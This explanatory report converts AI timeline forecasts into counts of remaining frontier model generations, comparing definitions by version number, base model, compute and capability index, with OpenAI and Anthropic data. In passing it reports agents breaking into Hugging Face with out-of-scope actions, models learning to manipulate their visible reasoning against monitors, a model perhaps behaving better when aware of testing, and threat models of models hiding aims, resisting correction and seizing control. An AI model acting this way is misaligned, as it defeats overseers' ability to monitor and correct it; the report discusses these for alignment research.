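# How many AI model generations remain: converting timeline forecasts into counts

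## What is a count of remaining model generations, and how is it worked out?

A count of remaining model generations is an estimate of how many new frontier models an AI developer will finish before AI reaches a specified level of ability. A frontier model is one whose capability is at or near the highest that any developer has reached at the time. Forecasts of advanced AI usually give dates, and the count converts a date into a number of models. Two people who agree on the date can still reach counts that differ by a factor of four if one assumes that a developer finishes a new model every twelve months and the other assumes every three.

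A count of remaining model generations is most useful to alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. They learn much of what they know by training a model, finding out where it misbehaves, and changing the training method for the next model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, a program feeds the network text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled way of behaving. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" and regards large training runs as experiments,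 whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

The next stage, post-training, is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also do much of their work on the model's conduct at this stage, and Pachocki distinguishes two methods. In one, a grader (usually another AI) scores the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution". This works well on average but can fail in situations unlike the ones the graders covered. The other method relies on what the model absorbed from human writing in pretraining, for instance by training it further on examples chosen to bring out good conduct. The effect can wear off if the model then goes through enough training on very hard objectives, because it may learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning towards whatever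 achieves them.

Finally, the developer tests the model, adds safeguards, and either releases it or keeps it for internal use. One base model can lead to several released models, so people differ over which of them count as a new generation. Broadly, a generation is one step in a developer's sequence of frontier models, and the spacing is the time between steps.

### Why count models as well as years

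No one has a theory that reliably predicts how a trained model will act in circumstances unlike its training. Pachocki thinks it unlikely that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, and concludes that the ability to test alignment methods is at present arguably more important than the methods themselves. Such testing requires trained models. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. That pattern would probably have been hard to predict from theory alone. Lessons also carry over to later models. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra, the first model to benefit from some long-prepared alignment work, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

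Some researchers think this is how the whole problem will be solved. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, goes further in the same article. He thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can fail at it many times and recover. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since new models need a great deal of capital, they improve rather slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise argues that the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look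 inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed.

Those who hold the opposing view agree that researchers learn from every model, but doubt that the lessons will carry over to the model that matters most. So far developers have been able to retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaved. If they finish a model that can successfully resist correction, they won't be able to apply the lessons of its mistakes to the next one. They also can't fully rehearse the situation beforehand, because a weaker model that tries to resist will fail. Leike accepts part of this, telling Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman. By September 2026 Pachocki was writing that machine intelligence had started to exceed that of humans in transformative ways, so the easy period may be ending. Evan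 Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about later ones.

The dispute is largely about whether bad tendencies become visible before they become uncontainable. Suppose that models above some capability level X can reliably hide their aims, and that only models above a much higher level Y could seize control. Researchers can then study the problem openly only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The generations between X and Y would add to the count, but researchers would learn little from them and might even be misled. Optimists answer that a model would behave this way only if it had an unlikely combination of traits. It would have to be unwilling to settle for anything less than control, and identify with its successors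 closely enough to wait for them to act. They expect partial versions of this behaviour to appear first, as small failures that gradually get bigger. That seems a fair expectation for clumsy models, but much less so for models clever enough to see that small failures would give them away.

There may also be few models in the range where study is most useful. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point to the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If a new generation arrived every six months, a transition that fast would include one or two generations near the human level. But Go is a narrow game with a perfectly clear score, and general-purpose models have not crossed the human range all at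 once. In the discussion of *Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review*, a post on whether capabilities might suddenly outrun alignment, one participant expects fairly smooth progress and some useful experience from each generation, but concedes that AI improving itself could undermine this argument. The reply is that the lack of a sharp break so far is only weak evidence that none will come.

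OpenAI's experience with one safety tool gives some support to each side. Its reasoning models work through problems in written steps, which researchers can read for signs of bad intent. This became possible only with a new kind of model, so a generation brought a new method as well as a new test. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on the tool less and less, because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. The cycle of testing revealed this decline, as the first view would predict, and the tool is becoming less reliable as models grow more capable, as the second would.

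Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better graders and fixes for models that game their scores to help for "the next few model generations", according to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The approaches that work now may be useful for nearly all the remaining generations if there are only a few, but someone will have to find replacements if there are many.

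A second advantage of a higher count, independent of the number of lessons, is that a fixed total gain in capability is divided into smaller steps. Each method then has to work across a smaller increase in capability before it is tested again. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* emphasizes this advantage, arguing that every plan involves a leap beyond the available feedback and that the remedy is to make the leaps much smaller.

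### Which milestone the count runs to

A count needs an end point. The broadest candidate is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but no one could say in which month that had happened. Forecasters therefore put their dates on narrower milestones. The most carefully specified ones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places this at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
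- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** In the wording of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes it concrete: given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

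An SAR is by definition also an AC, but it must have research taste too, which is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI extends the comparison with people from AI research to nearly all cognitive tasks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term and the least exact. It roughly means an AI that can do almost everything, but definitions vary so much that the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using it. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the group cites, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. At one generation a year, this difference in wording changes the count by 69 generations.

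A count applies to only one milestone, and the count to SAR is a poor guide to the count to TED-AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slowed down, but they gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### The formula

Let D be the number of months from now to the milestone, *a* the number of months since the developer's last generation, and S the spacing in months. The next generation then arrives S − *a* months from now, the one after that 2S − *a* months from now, and the *k*th one *k*S − *a* months from now. The *k*th generation is in time if *k*S − *a* is no greater than D, or in other words if *k* is no greater than (D + *a*) / S. The remaining count, N, is the largest whole number that satisfies this:

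**N = floor((D + a) / S)**

"Floor" means rounding down, so an unfinished model is not counted. By convention, the last of the N generations is the one that reaches the milestone, so researchers have N − 1 new generations to learn from before it. If N is 1, no new model comes before the one that reaches the milestone, but researchers can still apply what they have learned from existing models. If N is 0, an existing model would have to reach the milestone, perhaps after more post-training, and N − 1 has no meaning.

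Counts start from 6 December 2026 and use spacings of 3, 6 and 12 months. Unless otherwise stated, they also set *a* to zero, as if the developer had finished a generation that day. This gives the lowest possible count. If the next generation is not overdue, *a* is less than S, so its true value can raise N by at most one.

A milestone at the end of 2027 is 12 months and 25 days, or 12.8 months, after 6 December 2026. Dividing 12.8 by 3, 6 and 12 months per generation gives 4.27, 2.13 and 1.07, which round down to 4, 2 and 1 generations.

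| Spacing | Generations finished in 2027 | N | N − 1 | N if the milestone comes a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 March, 6 June, 6 September, 6 December | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 6 June, 6 December | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 6 December | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how sensitive the counts are to rounding. Because 12.8 is just above 12, which all three spacings divide evenly, moving the milestone to the end of November 2027 lowers the count in every row by one. The starting point can matter as much. If the developer's last generation came 2.2 months ago, the count at the three-month spacing is 5. An error of one would hardly matter in a count of twenty, but in counts this small it can determine whether there is one rehearsal or none.

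### Assumptions behind the formula

The calculation must use the same definition of a generation throughout. Counting every new version number gives a shorter time between generations than counting only new base models, even for the same developer in the same year.

It also requires the spacing to stay constant, but developers do not keep to a timetable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. In the example, a single six-week delay would reduce the count at a three-month spacing from 4 to 3, because the fourth model would arrive after 13.5 months. AI that speeds up research could instead shorten the spacing and raise the count.

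The formula counts only one developer's models. According to the same passage, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so more frontier models appear worldwide than any one company builds. Three developers that each produce a model every six months would produce six a year. How useful the extra models are depends on what the companies tell each other, because outsiders can usually study a rival's model only through its behaviour and know little about how it was trained.

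The formula uses a single number for D, but a serious forecast spreads its probability over many dates, so it implies a range of counts.

The last assumption is that capability increases in steps, one with each finished generation. If a developer keeps improving one base model through post-training, the milestone may fall between two generations, and researchers may learn from intermediate versions that are not counted.

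## What counts as one generation?

The formula uses the spacing between generations, which depends on which models we count. The five main criteria for a new generation are a new whole version number, a new base model, a fixed multiple of training compute, a fixed multiple of effective compute, and a fixed gain on a capability scale. For OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, these criteria give counts from zero to eleven.

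### Version numbers

Under the simplest definition, a new generation begins when a developer raises the number before the decimal point, as from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Developers' announcements often use the word this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, is subtitled "a new generation of intelligence". Anyone can check a count based on this definition, unlike counts based on the others.

Counting generations by version number is unreliable because a company can choose any number it likes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented GPT-5 as a significant leap over all the company's earlier models. But on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored only 3 points more than o3, which OpenAI had released four months before. The earlier o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, had scored 14 points more than GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not raise the GPT number for it.

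### Base models

Each pretraining run that starts from untrained weights begins a new base-model generation. Every model the developer post-trains from that base model belongs to the same generation. Further pretraining of an existing base model does not start a new generation.

This definition suits people who see pretraining as the main source of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor on a very large dataset. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives post-training a larger role, arguing that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

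Developers don't always announce a new base model, so outsiders have to look for signs of one. The best sign is a change in pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In Raschka's example, the model is given "I really like", and the loss for the next word, "chocolate", is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The pretraining loss is the average of this value over many words. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models post-trained from the same base should have the same loss. Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base, however, because separate pretraining runs can end up equally good.

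Counting base models leaves out gains from post-training, which can be large. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the fullest report of the figures Kaplan released, gives almost identical losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than any of the three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

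In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the rate of this effect using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good base models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of improvement of the best open models overall. At that rate, a developer would gain ten points in roughly 17 months without improving its base model. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

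### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. If C₀ is the training compute of the starting model and C is the highest reached since, the number of tenfold generations is log₁₀(C/C₀), rounded down. The number of hundredfold generations is half that logarithm, rounded down.

The measure appeals to people who want a physical quantity they can budget for or regulate. As 机器之心 notes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

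Few companies publish the figure, though. Epoch AI's dataset lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, labeled "speculative", and gives no figure for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Compute is also becoming a poor guide to capability. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, a fellow Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10²⁵. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used at most about three times as much compute, so a tenfold rule would put them in the same generation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

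The largest models may be exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, but Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's biggest models used more.

Effective compute is meant to correct this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If a developer uses three times as much compute as before, and new methods get four times as much out of each operation, effective compute has risen twelvefold. That counts as one tenfold generation, whereas the increase in raw compute alone would count as none. Forecasting models that project AI progress from its inputs tend to use effective compute. It reflects how progress now happens much better than raw compute does. For example, according to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without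 using more than 10²⁶ operations on any one model.

The weakness is that researchers infer the efficiency gain rather than observe it directly. They ask how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer model on some test, and the answer depends on the test. There may be no sensible answer if the older method could not have reached that result with any realistic amount of compute.

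### Gains on a capability scale

The remaining option is to define a generation as a fixed gain in capability, regardless of how developers build the models. For example, one generation could be a gain of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Single benchmarks are no use for this over several years, because models soon reach the top of them. The ECI joins many benchmarks together with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, explains that it places models and benchmarks on one scale and does not need every model to have taken every test. In the standard form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

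**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))**

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *k* is how steeply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model is expected to score 50%. If *k* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and *k* that best reproduce all the known results at once. Suppose one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C. Their results on B link the two models, and also link A to C.

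The theory doesn't determine the zero of the scale or the size of a point, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point generation is thus half the distance between those two models. Ten points near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as 10 points near the top, just as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 161, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 164, so a 5-point generation is no larger than the width of that interval.

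Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, usually called AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion reference page, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Claude Fable 5, for example, has an AECI of 169.9 and an ECI of 162.5.

### OpenAI's models, counted five ways

The table lists OpenAI's main models, leaving out GPT-4.1 and the Turbo, mini and Pro variants. The dates and scores come mostly from Epoch AI. The notes on base models rely on OpenAI's loss figures, as reported by 机器之心 and interpreted by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

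| Model | Release | ECI | Evidence about the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 113 (version of June 2023) | Starting point |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | New |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | New tokenizer, so almost certainly new |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | Same loss as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 | New; clearly lower loss |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Almost the same loss as GPT-4o |
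| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Not public |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | Not public |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | Loss close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Loss starts to fall, so probably new |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | Not public |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | Loss similar to GPT-4.5's |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | Not public |
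| GPT-6 Astra | By 12 September 2026 | – | Not public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – (AECI 176.4) | New since GPT-5.5; far lower loss |

Counting whole version numbers is easy: GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 make three.

The evidence supports at least five base models. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are two of them. GPT-4o is the third because it changed the tokenizer, the fixed list of text fragments that a model reads and writes, and that normally means pretraining again. GPT-5.3 probably had a new base model too, which makes four. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) places the break in OpenAI's loss trend in February 2026, the month GPT-5.3 was released. At least one more base model must have come between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The total is ten if GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also had their own base models and GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 did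 not share one.

For compute, we can only estimate the number of generations from a wide range of assumed growth rates, which are illustrative. If OpenAI's training compute grew twofold to fivefold a year over the 56 months from March 2022 to November 2026, there were one to three tenfold generations, and at most one hundredfold generation. If effective compute grew fivefold to thirtyfold a year, there were three to six tenfold generations, or one to three hundredfold ones.

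If a generation is a 10-point gain on the ECI, counting up from GPT-3.5's score of 113 puts the thresholds at about 123, 133, 143, 153 and 163. GPT-4 passed 123, and the preview version of o1 passed 133 in September 2024. The full version of o1 missed 143 by a fraction of a point, but o3 passed it. GPT-5.2 only just passed 153. GPT-6.2 Astra has almost certainly passed 163, since its AECI is 6.5 points above that of Claude Fable 5, whose ECI is 162.5. That makes five generations, or ten or eleven with 5-point steps. The starting point is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's scores for three versions of GPT-3.5 range from 113 to 118, a spread of half a 10-point generation.

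| Definition | OpenAI: GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic: Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole version number | 3 | 4 |
| New base model | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| Training compute × 10 | 1–3 (assumed growth) | 0–1 since February 2025 |
| Training compute × 100 | 0–1 (assumed growth) | Probably 0 since February 2025 |
| Effective compute × 10 | 3–6 (assumed growth) | 2–5 (assumed growth) |
| Effective compute × 100 | 1–3 (assumed growth) | 1–2 (assumed growth) |
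| ECI + 10 points | 5 | 4–5 (from Claude 2) |
| ECI + 5 points | 10–11 | 9–10 (from Claude 2) |

### Claude's names, sizes and numbers

Anthropic sells several sizes of model at once and numbers each on its own schedule. From smallest to largest, they are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and, since 2026, a class under the names Mythos and Fable. Fable 5 appeared on 9 June 2026 with an ECI score of 162.5, Sonnet 5 on 30 June with 155.9, and Opus 5 on 24 July with 161.6. Opus 4.8, released in May, scored 157.7, which is higher than Sonnet 5 despite its lower version number. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 4 points higher than the original but kept the same name.

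Counting by whole version numbers, there have been four generations since Claude 1. The losses that 机器之心 lists suggest that at least five models had a new base model: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mythos Preview, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss and may well share a base model, and so may Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. If Claude 2, Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each had a new base model too, the total is ten.

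The apparent rate of progress also depends on whether the largest class continues the Opus line or starts its own. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a chart of AECI scores published by METR, an independent evaluator, using different sets of models. The slope was about 35 points a year for Opus models alone and 27 to 29 for Mythos models. These trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models.

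### Hard cases

**A larger and a smaller model from the same period.** OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the same-day launch of a frontier model and a cheaper one for everyday work. The pair is one generation, even if the two have different base models, because the count includes only frontier models. Size names can change rank between releases. Sol was the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models but is the lower-tier model in GPT-6.2.

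The smaller models are still useful to researchers. Anthropic put four sizes through post-training as one batch and audited them for misaligned behaviour. As 机器之心 reports, the misalignment scores fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 through 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 and 2.79 for Opus 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is a small experiment on scale within one generation, but the result is weaker than it looks because Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often seemed aware of being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason.

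GPT-4.5 was a ".5" release with a new base model, so it was a new generation by base model but not by whole version number. It did not raise OpenAI's highest ECI score, because o1, released two months earlier, had scored 5 points higher. This report counts GPT-4.5 as a generation only when the question is about pretraining.

Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has an AECI of 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 and a bigger step than from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. N, the remaining count, includes only models *finished* after 6 December 2026, so it excludes the November model even if Anthropic releases it in January. For a researcher outside the company who can study only released models, a January release would still be a new model to learn from. Inside and outside researchers can therefore have different counts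 to the same date.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. On METR's chart, two unnamed Anthropic models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be checkpoints of a single pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate, which is too little for a generation on any of the five definitions. But two models can share a base model and still belong to different generations. If o1 and GPT-4o share one, the arrival of reasoning models would count as only a minor update under a strict base-model rule.

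### Which definition to use

A researcher who studies how reinforcement learning changes a model's goals gets a new cycle with every post-training run. None of the five definitions counts those runs. The nearest public substitute is the number of named releases. The table of OpenAI's models lists 14 named releases after GPT-3.5, compared with five to ten base models. The true number of cycles is higher because companies also post-train models they never release.

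Someone studying the effects of scale needs new base models and gains little from another round of post-training on an old one. A family of models in different sizes lets them do some of this work without waiting for a new base model, but it can't show what happens above the largest size.

A gain in ECI is the natural unit for safeguards that have to work up to some level of ability, such as a system that monitors AI agents, because it doesn't matter whether the extra ability came from pretraining or post-training. Ten-point steps are more reliable than 5-point ones, given the error bars. Effective compute is better for projecting progress from budgets and research effort, and raw compute is better for questions about chips and electricity.

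Whole version numbers are mainly useful for working out what other people mean by "generation". For example, Paul Christiano hopes that certain methods will help for "the next few model generations". Three generations took OpenAI four and a half years when counted by whole version number, but about 16 months on average when counted in 5-point steps on the ECI.

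## Does AI progress come in generations at all?

All five definitions divide AI progress into steps, but anyone can divide even a steadily rising quantity into steps. A parent can count a child's height in ten-centimetre units, although no child grows ten centimetres overnight. The definitions therefore don't establish whether models improve in jumps, and a count of remaining generations is much less useful if models improve gradually.

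In the staircase picture, capability jumps when a developer finishes a new base model and changes little until the next one. Each step gives researchers something clearly new to study. In the smooth picture, capability rises almost continuously as researchers improve data, algorithms and post-training, and each release shows the level reached by then. A developer that released models twice as often would double its count of models, but each would differ from the last by half as much.

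Until recently the public evidence mostly favoured the view that progress is smooth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) pointed out that developers had finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that none had brought a very large jump. Its main yardstick was METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but the doubling time was nearer 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. These figures describe a curve that gradually steepens, and they don't show where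 one base model ends and the next begins.

But an average can hide jumps in individual abilities. If a hundred abilities each appear overnight, on dates scattered evenly over five years, an index that counts them will rise in nearly a straight line. dprkay suspects that ECI scores also lean towards straight lines because benchmark makers write new tests in response to new models, and developers train new models in response to the tests.

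### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss is a cleaner test of whether progress comes in steps, because it leaves out nearly everything that post-training adds, but developers rarely publish it. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training.

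The losses are easier to read as probabilities. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token, or text fragment. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the newest models in the table come from KIberblick. Those for the models in between come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
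|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki links these small-looking gains to large changes in what models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could usefully reason in written steps, which made the later reasoning models possible. When OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single thread on its internal chat. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks possibly no one is testing for them yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would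 arrive at which loss, so new abilities can come as a surprise even when loss falls smoothly.

Loss did not fall at a steady rate. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend make the later fall between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

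The slow period before the break was uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4.5 did noticeably better, but GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, was back near GPT-4's level. The rate of 0.022 a year is an average of one big drop and a long plateau, which looks much more like progress in steps than a steady decline in loss.

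Part of the plateau may come from how OpenAI measured loss. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. A tokenizer with longer fragments needs fewer predictions to cover the same text, but each prediction is harder. Suppose a passage takes 100 old fragments at a loss of 0.91 each, for a total of 91. If the new tokenizer splits it into 90 fragments, an equally good model would score about 1.01 per fragment. A score of 0.904 would then mean that the new model's total loss on the passage was about a tenth lower, but the chart would show almost no improvement.

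The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the graph is an artifact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small. It also matters that the test material is code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers still adjust in pretraining. Raising this share would lower a model's loss on code without necessarily improving the model at anything else.

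Equal falls in loss don't mean equal gains in ability, either. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every word of a text, so loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where it is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Close to the floor, very small improvements in loss could correspond to big leaps in ability.

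### Nearly equal loss, very different capability

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internal system. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. But Kaplan also set the losses beside AECI scores, and three Claude Sonnets show the same mismatch between loss and capability as GPT-4o, o1 and o3. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the pairs:

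| Model | Release | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |

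The Sonnet models gained 10 points in eight months with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, more than three times the yearly rate Ivanov found for open models at a fixed loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, shows the reverse.

Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A better base model raises the level from which post-training starts, and developers differ in how much they improve on it. Loss and ability also may not match exactly because loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a model that is right more often can still have a worse loss if it is overconfident when wrong.

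Post-training gains also arrive more gradually. Developers can apply a new round of reinforcement learning to an existing base model within months, and they release the results as they go. The arrival of reasoning models, the largest change in post-training so far, appears on the ECI as a steeper slope. Epoch AI found that frontier scores began rising faster around the time these models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

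In an entry from late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) breaks the ECI trend down by developer and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's line is fairly straight before and after its break. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up is the same reasoning effect, a year later.

### The two measures give different counts

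The data suggest that pretraining moves in steps and that post-training fills the gaps between them. A count of generations based on loss will therefore differ from one based on capability, and which count is higher changes over time. In the table, a loss generation is a drop of 0.08, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a capability generation is a gain of 10 points on the ECI. The table assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 0.76, which is probably close.

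| Period at OpenAI | Fall in loss | Loss generations | Gain in ECI | Capability generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (12 months) | 0.08 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (33 months) | Close to 0 | 0 | 27 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra (11 months) | About 0.15 | 1, nearly 2 | Probably more than 10 | 1 |

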